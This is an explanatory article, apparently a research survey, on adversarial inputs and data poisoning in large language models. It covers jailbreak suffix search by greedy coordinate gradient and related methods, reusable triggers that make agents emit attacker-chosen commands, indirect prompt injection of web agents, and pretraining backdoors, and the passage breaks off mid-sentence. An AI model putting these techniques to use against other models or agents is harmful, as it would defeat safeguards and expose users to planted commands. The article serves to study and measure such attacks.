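# Adversarial Inputs and Data Poisoning in Large Language Models: How They Work, Why Models Are Susceptible, and How Well Defences Hold

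## What are adversarial inputs and data poisoning?

An adversarial input is text, an image or other input crafted to make a trained machine-learning model produce an output its developer did not intend. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are open to both because developers train them on text written by strangers and let them read more of it once they are in use. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a shopping assistant built into a browser. A dishonest seller plants text in a product page, which makes the assistant more likely to recommend the product when it processes the page for a customer. An attack can do more damage when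 the target is an agent, a model that can run commands or operate other software.

### Tokens, probabilities and loss

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that range from a single character to a whole word. The network represents each token as an embedding, which is a list of numbers. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues trained several models from scratch in order to poison them. The models had a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, and each embedding in the largest model was 2,560 numbers long.

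The network uses the embeddings of all the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), in *LLM Security*, write this as a function f(t₁, …, tₙ) whose value is a probability distribution over token n + 1. Software then picks one token from the distribution, usually at random, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the pick favours the most likely tokens, and at any temperature above zero the same prompt can lead to different answers.

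The loss measures how wrong a model's prediction was. It is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each number it depends on increases. During training, an algorithm repeatedly uses the gradient to move the network's weights (its adjustable numbers, often billions of them) a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal explain that attackers instead take the gradient with respect to the input, to learn which changes to the input would push the output towards an error.

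Perplexity comes from the same quantity. It is the exponential of the average loss over a text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 20 corresponds to an even choice among 20 tokens at each step. Random-looking strings have much higher perplexity than ordinary prose, so a defender can use perplexity to screen prompts.

### Pretraining, post-training and refusal

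Developers train a model in stages, starting with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web. Everything after that is called post-training. In instruction tuning, the model learns from pairs of instructions and good answers. In preference training, it learns from human judgements about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning, it tries tasks, and a reward strengthens whatever worked. Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. Hu and colleagues pretrained on about 100 billion tokens of web text, then used fewer than 150,000 instruction examples, 9,369 preference pairs and 200 command-line tasks. A company can check post-training datasets of that size, but nobody reads all the pretraining text.

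A model learns to refuse harmful requests during post-training. Developers train it on such requests paired with refusals, or mark the refusal as the better of two answers. Both methods raise the probability of the tokens that begin a refusal. Other answers become less probable, but no separate rule in the network blocks them, and the model can still produce some of them.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured how often repeated sampling produces harmful answers. They gave 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small model that Meta released in 2023. With one answer per request, none of the 50 succeeded. They then sampled 100 answers to each request, keeping the original wording and using an ordinary temperature, and a second language model judged that half of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. The 50% is rough, because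 some of the answers were incoherent and the researchers had not validated the judge. Their description of refusal as "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion" still fits how the training works. A jailbreak is an adversarial input that gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, and it only has to make an already possible answer more likely.

### Attacks at use time and at training time

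The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a standard vocabulary for the field. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks first by the stage at which the attacker acts. With an adversarial input, the attacker acts while the model is in use and controls some or all of what it reads, but doesn't change its weights. The attacker may be the user or a third party, like the dishonest seller, whose text reaches the model through a web page or an email. Security researchers call the third-party case indirect prompt injection. With data poisoning, the attacker acts before or during training and controls part of the data, and the person who later types the prompt may have no part in the attack.

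An attacker may poison training data to make a model worse at everything, or wrong about a few chosen inputs. Most research on poisoning language models concerns a third aim, which is to plant a backdoor. A backdoor is a behaviour that the model learns from poisoned data and shows only when a trigger is present. The trigger is a string or situation that the attacker chose before training.

A universal trigger sequence is a short string of tokens that causes the same failure when an attacker adds it to many different prompts. (Placed at the end of the prompt, it is called a suffix.) It can look identical to a backdoor trigger from outside, since both are odd strings that produce bad behaviour. But a backdoor trigger works only because someone planted it, whereas an attacker finds a universal trigger sequence by searching for a weakness in a model whose training data may be clean. Hu and colleagues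 separated the two cases by comparing poisoned models with a control. The poisoned models issued the attacker's command when the trigger was present, and in at most 0.06% of samples when it was absent. Models with the same architecture and clean pretraining data never issued it, with or without the trigger.

A backdoor attacker no longer always has to supply the trigger. One trigger in Hu and colleagues' experiments is a family of ordinary-looking file paths that a victim's own request could contain, which leaves the attacker nothing to do after training. Backdoors therefore don't always fit Vassilev and colleagues' description of them as the one kind of attack that needs control of both the training data and the later input.

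### What the attacker can see

Attacks also differ in the access they need. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, as anyone can for a model whose weights are public. With black-box access, the attacker can only send prompts and see the answers. Some services fall between the two because they return some of the output probabilities with each answer, which can help an attacker considerably. For example, a model might refuse two versions of a prompt, but the opening word of a compliant answer might have a probability of 0.001 after the first version and 0.02 after the second. An attacker who sees these probabilities can choose to develop the second version, while the refusals alone would give almost no basis for choosing.

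Vassilev and colleagues use a broader definition of white-box, in which the attacker also knows the training data and any defences, and call everything between white-box and black-box grey-box. Few real attackers know this much, but assuming they do tests a system against the worst case. A defence tested only against attackers who don't know about it has not been tested rigorously. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack.

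A black-box attacker cannot compute the target model's gradients, but can craft an input on a different model and try it on the target. If the input works there too, the attack transfers.

### Counting successes

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack produces the intended behaviour. The number means little without knowing how successes were counted. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates usually give the share of harmful requests that succeeded, not the share of individual attempts. A request with 49 failed attempts and one successful attempt can therefore count as a success.

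Pass@k states the rule openly: sample k answers to each prompt, and count the prompt as a success if at least one of them shows the behaviour. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used the measure for programming problems, where one working program among many tries solves the problem. An attacker may also need to succeed only once. If every answer has the same independent chance p of showing the behaviour, then

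Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 5%, Pass@1 is 5%. The chance that all 32 answers fail is 0.95³², or about 19%, so Pass@32 is about 81%. Pass@32 is higher only because the attacker makes more attempts.

Prompts are rarely all alike, though, and that changes the sum. Let one prompt in ten produce the behaviour half the time and the other nine never. The average chance per answer is still 5%, but Pass@32 is now 10%, since no number of retries helps with the nine. Hu and colleagues' figures show the same effect. For their largest model after post-training, with a rare string as the backdoor trigger, Pass@1 was 1.8% and Pass@32 was 10.5%, where the formula would give about 44%. With the file paths, the two figures were 50.9% and 92.7%, where the formula gives practically 100%. (All four are averages over three training runs, which themselves differed a good deal.) Neither measure can stand in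 for the other, and a Pass@32 figure has to come from the samples themselves. Chen and colleagues draw n answers per problem, count the c successes, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n include no success.

Comparisons go wrong when studies mix these rules. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published contest between two attacks on a Llama 2 model, which one had won by 89% to 31%. The winner's score rested on the most promising of 392 answers to each request, the loser's on a single answer. They also sampled 50 answers to each of 160 unaltered requests from another Llama 2 model, at a very high temperature, and reached 83% with no attack at all. The best jailbreak in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, under a slightly different judge. (The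 160 requests include some, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, that hardly count as harmful.)

How success is judged can affect an attack's measured success rate even more than the number of tries. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates a harmful request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, and translates the answer back. The attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases when any answer without a listed refusal phrase counted as a success, but in only 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. On one of the three target models, 31 of 50 selected answers only translated the request back into English.

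### From spam filters to language models

Data poisoning predates modern language models. Vassilev and colleagues trace the first attacks to 2006, against systems that learned to recognise computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) turned the choice of poisoned data into an optimisation problem. A support vector machine separates two classes by the boundary with the widest margin. The attack moves a malicious training point step by step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error on validation data. According to the survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a single such point raised the error on images of handwritten digits to 15–20%, though the attacker needed full knowledge of the learning algorithm and its training data.

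The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change to each that would make the network give it a wrong label of their choosing. They found one for every image they tried, usually too small for a person to notice. These crafted changes did more damage than much heavier random noise. On images of digits, one classifier was still right about half the time when noise made the digits hard for people to read, but crafted changes with roughly a sixteenth of the noise's spread brought accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different data.

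*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) describes adding a distracting sentence to a paragraph without changing the right answer to the question about it. The average score of 16 published systems, measured by overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75% to 36%. When the added words did not have to be grammatical, the average score of four of the systems fell to 7%.

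Jia and Liang needed a new standard for what counts as a fair change, because the one for images does not carry over to text. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual definition for images, in which the distance ‖x − x̃‖ between the original and the altered version is very small and the two can look identical. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so an attacker can change thousands of them very slightly. Tokens are discrete, so an attacker cannot change "cat" by a tiny amount, and replacing a word is visible. That may not matter to someone attacking a chatbot they are using themselves, since they have nobody to hide the change from. Discreteness also makes the attack harder to compute. A gradient may show that moving an embedding a little in some direction would help, but the moved embedding generally matches no token, so the attacker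 has to substitute a real token and check whether it still helps. Search algorithms for text are largely ways of choosing those substitutions.

Researchers disagree about why trained models have these weaknesses, and the three main explanations are linearity, overfitting and complexity. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes them to linearity, the tendency of a network's output to change in proportion to its input, so that many tiny changes to the input add up to a large change in the output. An earlier explanation was overfitting, in which a model fits the accidents of its training examples instead of the pattern behind them. The third explanation is that a network complex enough to learn almost any function may, as Szegedy and colleagues suggested, learn one that behaves strangely on inputs its developers never examined.

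## How is a universal trigger sequence found?

An attacker who wants one short string to work on many prompts can treat the search for it as an optimisation problem. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, put the problem in the form that later work still uses. Let x₁, …, xₘ be a set of prompts and y the output the attacker wants. The task is to choose the tokens t of the trigger sequence so as to minimise

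L(y | t, x₁) + … + L(y | t, xₘ)

where L(y | t, x) is the model's loss on the output y when it reads the trigger sequence together with the prompt x. A low sum means that the same tokens work on most of the prompts. Whether they also work on new prompts is a separate matter, which the attacker can test on prompts left out of the search.

Computing the sum for one candidate takes only one run of the model on each prompt, but there are too many candidates to try them all. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size of Llama 2's, there are about 10⁹⁰ sequences of 20 tokens. Even if an attacker changes only one token in an existing sequence, there are 640,000 options (20 positions times 32,000 tokens). The attacker can use the gradient to guess, with little computation, which of these are worth trying.

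### Estimating the effect of a swap

The guess comes from Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, a method for attacking text classifiers. Suppose token a stands at some position, and the attacker is thinking of replacing it with token b. Write e_a and e_b for their embeddings, and g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. If the loss changed in a straight line between the two embeddings, the gradient would give the change exactly. It does not, but the straight line is still a usable approximation:

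L(b) − L(a) ≈ g · (e_b − e_a)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. Ebrahimi and colleagues write the same estimate differently. They represent a token as a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. A swap moves the 1 from place a to place b, so the estimated change is ∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a. The two versions agree because the network multiplies this list by its table of embeddings to get the token's embedding, so ∂L/∂x_b equals g · e_b.

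Running the model once gives the loss, and one backward pass gives the gradient g at each position. Scoring all 640,000 swaps then takes only multiplication and addition.

A toy case shows how good the estimate is. Take a vocabulary of five tokens whose embeddings have two numbers each, and a trigger sequence of one token, at present "the". Let the loss depend on the token's embedding (u, v) as follows:

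L = ½(u − 2)² + ¼(v − 3)²

This loss is simpler than any real network's and can be checked by hand. The embedding of "the" is (1, 1), which gives a loss of 1.5. That corresponds to a 22% probability of the target output. The gradient there is (u − 2, ½(v − 3)) = (−1, −1).

| Replacement | Embedding | Difference from "the" | Estimated change in loss | Real change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | −1.00 | −0.81 |
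| green | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | −2.00 | −1.25 |
| river | (4, 2) | (3, 1) | −4.00 | +0.75 |
| seven | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | +1.00 | +1.50 |

The estimate is fairly close for "lamp", whose embedding is near that of "the", and badly wrong for "river", whose embedding is furthest away. An attacker who trusted the estimate would pick "river" and lower the target's probability from 22% to 11%. If they computed the real loss for the two tokens with the best estimates, they would pick "green" instead and raise the probability to 78%. Because tokens are discrete, the attacker can't take a smaller step to stay where the estimate is accurate, so they have to check the real loss.

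To find a universal trigger sequence, the attacker averages the gradient over the prompts. If a second prompt in the toy case had the gradient (1.5, −1), the average would be (0.25, −1). "Green" would then score −0.75 and "river" −0.25, so adding the second prompt would change which word the attacker chooses.

Ebrahimi and colleagues altered one text at a time rather than searching for a universal sequence. They looked for the swap that would most increase the loss on the correct answer, whereas trigger searches look for the one that would most decrease the loss on a chosen wrong answer. Their main target was a classifier that read news articles character by character and sorted them into four topics. When allowed to change up to a tenth of the characters, the attack made the classifier at least 90% confident in a wrong topic on more than 90% of articles. People classified the altered articles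 almost as accurately as the originals.

Swapping whole words was much harder, because a new word can change what a text means. When Ebrahimi and colleagues required each new word to resemble the old one, one or two swaps fooled a film-review classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. A trigger sequence avoids this restriction because it adds to the original text without changing it.

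### The first universal sequences

Wallace and colleagues used this estimate to search for a trigger. They put a filler sequence, such as "the the the", in front of every text in a batch and computed the average gradient. At each position in the sequence, they took the replacements with the best estimates, measured the real loss of each, and kept the few best sequences to build on at the next position, a method called beam search. Then they repeated the process with new batches.

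The researchers tested the method on four kinds of model and measured success differently for nearly every one. For the first, a classifier of film reviews, they barred words that express sentiment, because any strongly negative word might push the classifier towards a negative verdict. Accuracy on positive reviews still fell from 86.2% to 46% with one added word, 29.1% with three and 13% with ten. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) reports the same pattern on DistilBERT, a small transformer (the type of network that modern language models use). Five tokens cut its accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%, and ten cut it to 0.4%.

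SNLI is a collection of sentence pairs used to train models to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Adding one ordinary English word to the start of the second sentence reduced accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. The attack was much less effective on contradictory pairs, where the five best words Wallace and colleagues found lowered accuracy by an average of only 8 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model.

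For reading comprehension, the researchers used SQuAD, in which a model answers a question by picking out a stretch of a paragraph. They placed an answer of their choosing in front of the paragraph, surrounded it with tokens found by the search, and counted a success only when the model gave exactly that answer. The attack succeeded on 31.6% of "why" questions and on 44% to 48% of "who", "when" and "where" questions. The paper's abstract reports 72% for "why" questions, but that figure comes from a different model. The researchers had shortened the sequence by deleting tokens, queried that second model to see which deletions helped, and reported the best version, so the 72% is partly a result of selection.

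The last target was the 117-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Wallace and colleagues wrote thirty racist statements and searched for six tokens that made such text more probable. They read 100 outputs and judged 63 explicitly racist. One of the six tokens names an ethnic group, so they also ran the model on that token alone, and only 2 outputs in 100 were explicitly racist.

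GPT-2 had no training in refusing anything. Chatbots do, and the automatic searches available in the early 2020s mostly failed against them.

### The greedy coordinate gradient method

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for a suffix that makes a model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing to the request and restating it. If the model starts that way, the most probable continuation is usually the rest of the answer. The search targets only this opening because a full harmful answer would fit only one request, and a model could comply in many other words. The target includes the restatement because a suffix could otherwise make a bare "sure" more probable just by changing the subject.

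The search for a single request then goes as follows.

1. Start with a suffix of 20 filler tokens.
2. Compute the gradient at all 20 positions. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the best estimated change in loss, which makes 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Draw 512 of these swaps at random, and run the model on each resulting suffix to get the real loss.
4. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss and go back to step 2. Stop after 500 rounds.

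To find a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues add up the losses and gradients over several requests. They first limit the size of each gradient so that no single request dominates. They begin with one request and add the next only when the current suffix works on all the earlier ones. This worked better than using every request from the start.

For one request, the search takes 512 × 500 = 256,000 evaluations of the loss, plus 500 gradient computations. With 25 requests, each round takes 25 times as many evaluations, so a universal search could need up to 6.4 million. Checking every possible swap in the 20-token string would take 640,000 evaluations per request in a single round, compared with 512 here.

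Nearly all of this method already existed in AutoPrompt, from 2020, which also shortlists tokens by gradient and then checks the real loss. But AutoPrompt chooses one position first and tries replacements only there, while Zou and colleagues draw candidate replacements from all positions at once. With the same number of evaluations per round, this small change raised the success rate for making a model output one exact harmful string from 25% to 88% on Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, and from 3% to 57% on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

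To test universality, they built one suffix on 25 harmful requests and tried it on 100 others. It worked on 98% of them with Vicuna and 84% with Llama 2. An attack counted as a success if the model made any reasonable attempt to do what the request asked, which a person sometimes judged. AutoPrompt also reached 98% on Vicuna, so the new method's advantage was on Llama 2, the better-defended model.

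Surprisingly, suffixes tailored to each request succeeded only 56% of the time on Llama 2, less often than the universal suffix. One possible reason is that the universal search could use up to 25 times as many evaluations to find its one suffix.

### Mixing tokens instead of swapping them

Greedy coordinate gradient runs the model 512 times to change one token. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, avoid this with a continuous relaxation, which lets each position hold a mixture of tokens during the search. Every token in the vocabulary gets a weight between 0 and 1, the weights add up to 1, and the model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings. Because this average changes smoothly with the weights, the attacker can adjust all 20 positions at once in small steps.

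An ordinary gradient step could make some weights negative, or leave them adding up to something other than 1. Earlier relaxations corrected this after each step. Biswas and colleagues use exponentiated gradient descent, which multiplies where the usual method subtracts:

new weight = old weight × exp(−η × gradient) ÷ total

Here η is the step size, which they set to 0.1. Dividing by the total makes the weights add up to 1 again. Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and gradients of 1, 0 and −1. After one step the weights are about 0.465, 0.308 and 0.227, so weight has moved towards the third token. No weight can become negative.

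An attacker can't type a mixture of tokens into a chatbot, so after each step the method takes the token with the most weight at every position, computes the loss of the resulting suffix, and keeps the best suffix so far. A mixture may have a low loss when the suffix taken from it does not, so Biswas and colleagues add two terms to the loss that push each position towards a single token. They also prove that the basic method converges, but the proof covers only models with a smooth loss and doesn't cover the variant they used in their experiments.

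They tested five open models of about 7 billion weights on 200 harmful requests, 50 from each of four collections, and built a separate suffix for each request. An attack counted as a success only if two automatic judges both rated the answer harmful. Success rates ranged from 20.5% on Llama 2 to 60.0% on Mistral. Greedy coordinate gradient reached 13.5% and 49.5% on the same two models and took far longer to run.

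Those figures for the older method are low. One of the four collections was Zou and colleagues' own, and greedy coordinate gradient succeeded on only 6 of its 50 requests (12%) with Llama-2-7B-Chat. They had reported 56% for the same model. The stricter judging probably explains much of the gap.

Biswas and colleagues also built universal suffixes, one for each model and collection. The suffixes worked on 12.5% of requests with Llama 2 and up to 52.0% with Mistral. But they tested each suffix on the same 50 requests they had used to build it, so these results are weak evidence of how well the suffixes would work on new requests.

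### Choosing the output afterwards

A suffix that gets a chatbot to comply is of limited use against an agent. An attacker who wants an agent to run a particular command needs the model to produce that command exactly, in the format the surrounding software expects. With the methods above, the attacker would have to run a new search for each new command.

Wallace and colleagues had already come across a way around this. In their reading comprehension attack, they replaced the target answer with another and left the surrounding tokens unchanged. The success rate rose from 31.6% to 44.5% on "why" questions and fell only from 48.3% to 40.8% on "who" questions. The surrounding tokens evidently directed the model to whatever text was between them.

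Liang, Li and Yu (2024), in *Universal and Context-Independent Triggers for Precise Control of LLM Outputs*, searched for a trigger that an attacker can reuse to produce different outputs. Their injected text has a payload in the middle, which is the output the attacker wants, and a fixed trigger sequence on each side. The search optimises only the two sequences, and the attacker can change the payload later without further optimisation.

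To make the pair work anywhere, they trained it on 5,000 examples from public collections of instructions. They inserted the payload and its two triggers at a random point in each user message and set the payload as the target output. The payloads were wrong answers in the right format, nonsense, or answers to different questions. Half of the examples used JSON, a format that software can read.

The optimiser was a modified version of greedy coordinate gradient. It kept multiple candidates at once and swapped several tokens at a time. In the early rounds it scored only the start of the output, because a model that has begun to copy the payload tends to continue. It also gave extra weight to the least probable token of the target, which makes sense when one wrong character can stop a command from running.

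Liang and colleagues attacked two open models, Qwen-2 7B and Llama-3.1 8B, with a separate pair of triggers for each. They held back 800 examples for testing and measured success in three ways, the strictest requiring the output to match the payload exactly. The triggers worked across different tasks and surrounding texts. Anyone who obtained a pair could use it without knowing how to run the search.

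An attacker who plants text in a web page to manipulate a web agent also can't know what the user will ask for. *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) adapts greedy coordinate gradient to this case by summing the loss over many prompts. Each prompt combines a web page with a user's goal, and the trigger is placed in a part of the page that an outsider could control.

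*SEAL* (2026), which attacks agents through the tools they use, first finds a separate trigger for each context and then merges them into one. At each position, the merging starts from the average embedding of the separate triggers' tokens. Making every context share a token generally raises the loss, and *SEAL* estimates the increase with the same straight-line approximation as HotFlip. The estimate is more reliable where the gradients from different contexts point in similar directions.

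### Trigger sequences that read like language

Most of these searches produce gibberish, which a defender can screen out by its high perplexity. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for three-word sequences that read like English. They took the 100 best candidates for each position from Wallace and colleagues' algorithm and kept only the combinations that fitted a common grammatical pattern, such as adverb, adjective, noun. They then ranked these sequences by a score combining the classifier's loss with each phrase's perplexity under GPT-2.

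The target was a classifier of film reviews. Its accuracy fell from 91% to 4% on positive reviews and from 89% to 12% on negative ones.

These numbers look better than the 2019 results, but the task was easier because Arockiaraj and colleagues allowed sentiment words, and their phrases consist of little else. A positive review that opens with three words of disgust is no longer plainly positive, so it is less surprising when a classifier calls it negative. Writing one common word of disapproval three times, with no search, cut accuracy on positive reviews to 38%. Drawing words at random and keeping the most damaging ones cut it to 11%. The original gradient search cut it to 9%, so the gradient adds little when sentiment words are allowed.

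They also tried to repair the classifier by training it on reviews with triggers attached, finding new triggers after each round. Accuracy under attack rose from 12% to 48% according to the abstract, or from 3% to 49% according to the detailed results. Either way, the attack still succeeded on about half of the reviews. Ebrahimi and colleagues had seen a smaller gain with their news classifier, where training on altered articles lowered the attack's success rate from 98% to 69%.

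An attacker can also find triggers without gradients by having another language model write them. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy et al., 2025) uses this approach to make reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, answer mathematics problems incorrectly. In its method, CatAttack, GPT-4o adds a phrase to a problem without altering the problem itself. A cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, tries to solve it, and a judge model compares its answer with the known one. If the answer is right, GPT-4o is given the result and revises the phrase, up to 20 times.

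DeepSeek V3 solved 1,618 of the 2,000 starting problems. For 574 of those (35%), the method found a phrase that made V3 fail. DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model that was the intended target, also appeared to fail on 114 of the 574 altered problems. The researchers checked these 114 by hand and found that only about 60% still had the same meaning as the original, and that R1 was actually wrong on about 80% of that group. From the phrases in the remaining problems, they picked three that did not depend on the problem: a piece of financial advice, a fact about cats, and a question suggesting a wrong number as the answer.

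They added the three sentences to 225 new problems. R1's error rate tripled from 1.5% to 4.5%, which is the paper's main result. But the 4.5% includes every problem that R1 got wrong with any of the three sentences, so the attack had three chances at each problem. If R1's errors were independent from one run to the next, three runs at an error rate of 1.5% would produce at least one error 4.4% of the time without any attack. Errors tend to fall on the same hard problems, so the rate expected by chance is probably lower, but the increase still can't all be attributed to the added sentences.

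The results for single sentences are a better guide. Two of the sentences multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7 and 2.0, and the third left it unchanged. Going by the paper's numbering, the third was the fact about cats, although according to the abstract it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The question with the wrong number did the most damage, and it is more a misleading hint than an irrelevant remark. All of these effects are small in absolute terms, since 1.5% of 225 problems is three or four problems.

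The sentences also made R1 write more. In 16% of cases its answer was more than twice as long as for the unaltered problem, which raises the cost for whoever pays for the tokens. Some of that may be chance too, because a reasoning model's answers to the same problem vary in length from run to run.

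## Why does one sequence work on many prompts, and when does it work on other models?

Researchers often use "universal" both for suffixes that work on many prompts and for suffixes that transfer to other models, but a suffix can do one without the other. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024), many suffixes worked on new kinds of request to the same model but failed on other models. The journal version has a more exact title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025).

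A suffix can work on other harmful requests even when the attacker optimised it for only one. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, used greedy coordinate gradient to build 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They built each suffix on a single harmful request and then tried it on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of these, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

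### How a suffix affects the answer

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called an activation, at each token's position and updates it layer by layer. Attention is the only step that moves information from one position to another, so a suffix can affect the answer only through attention. Each layer has several attention heads. Each head assigns weights that add up to 1 to the current position and the earlier ones, and the positions with the most weight contribute most to the result.

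Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's message to mark where the answer begins. The model computes the first token of its answer from the activation at the last of these tokens.

In 1,000 successful attacks, Ben-Tov and colleagues cut the attention links between the suffix and one group of later tokens at a time. Nearly every attack failed when they cut the links to the template tokens, but attacks failed only occasionally when they cut the links to the answer itself. To check whether the suffix worked only by making the model open with "Sure", they repeated the test with an agreeable opening already written into the answer. For most suffixes, cutting the links to the template tokens still stopped more than 60% of the attacks.

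They also tried the reverse, pairing 300 failed attacks with successful attacks on the same requests and copying the attention output at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded, even though the prompt still contained the ineffective suffix. Both experiments changed the computation directly, so their results are causal evidence. In this model, the attack needs the route through the template tokens, and the attention output there is usually enough for it to succeed.

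To find out how much of that information comes from the suffix, Ben-Tov and colleagues calculated a dominance score. Let v be the total attention output at the last template token in some layer, and v_s the part of it that comes from the suffix. Then

dominance = (v_s · v) / (v · v)

Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1), the request (0, 1) and everything else (1, 0). The total v is (4, 2), so v · v is 20. The suffix scores 14/20 = 0.7, the request 0.1 and the rest 0.2. The scores always add up to 1, so a suffix with a very high score leaves little for the request.

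The suffixes from greedy coordinate gradient scored over 1.5 times as high as other added text, including random characters, formatting instructions and a handwritten jailbreak. In successful attacks, the request's own contribution was close to zero in many layers. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking. It suggests an explanation for universality, since a suffix that drowns out the request at this point should work whatever the request is. (The answer still addresses the request, presumably because its tokens can attend to the request directly.)

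If the explanation is right, more universal suffixes should have higher dominance. They tended to across 350 suffixes, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in the layer where the link was strongest. This moderate correlation leaves most of the differences between suffixes unexplained. It also held among attacks that the model refused, so high dominance isn't just a by-product of the model complying.

Two further experiments test for causation, not just correlation. In the first, Ben-Tov and colleagues added a term to the search that rewards attention from the template tokens to the suffix. The average share of requests on which a suffix worked rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma 2, from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The gain on Qwen is within the reported margins of error.

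In the second, they weakened the hijacking while the model was running. A defender doesn't know which tokens belong to a suffix, so the method takes the strongest 1% of all attention links from the user's message to the template tokens and reduces them to a tenth of their strength. On a set of attack prompts that had a 60% success rate on each model, the rate fell to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen 2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points. However, these suffixes came from searches against undefended models, and an adaptive attacker could look for one that spreads its influence over many weaker links.

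### Position in the prompt

Nearly all of this research puts the trigger sequence at the end of the prompt. *SlotGCG* (Jeong, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that is where the model is most vulnerable. For each of 50 harmful requests, the study inserted five tokens at every possible position in turn, running a short search against Llama 2 7B each time. The position with the lowest loss differed from request to request and was never the end.

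The loss tended to be lower where attention from the template tokens to the inserted tokens was higher, which fits Ben-Tov and colleagues' account. For most requests, the positions that received the most attention were largely the same before and after the search. A position's susceptibility therefore seems to depend more on the request than on the inserted tokens. But the search used five tokens and 100 rounds, which makes it much weaker than the usual search with 20 tokens and 500 rounds, and the ranking of positions is based on the loss rather than on whether the model complied.

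### The refusal direction

Attention explains how a suffix reaches the point where the answer starts, but not why the model then complies. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) provides a likely part of the explanation. The refusal direction is the average of a model's activations at the end of many harmful prompts minus the same average for harmless prompts. It is a list of numbers that points from "harmless" towards "harmful" inside the model. The direction has a causal effect on refusal, since adding it to the activations makes the model refuse harmless prompts and removing it makes the model refuse fewer harmful ones.

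Arditi and colleagues looked at the eight attention heads that contribute most to this direction on harmful requests. When an adversarial suffix was attached, these heads contributed much less, and their attention shifted from the request to the suffix. Random suffixes didn't have this effect. The finding connects hijacking with refusal, but it comes from observing the heads while the suffix was present.

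*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea on a much larger scale. For each of four models, the study built 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 per model. It tried every suffix on the 99 requests that suffix was not built for, giving 990,000 results per model. A language model judged the answers, and a person who checked 2,000 of its verdicts agreed with 98.65% of them.

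They asked whether four quantities could predict which suffixes would work on which requests:

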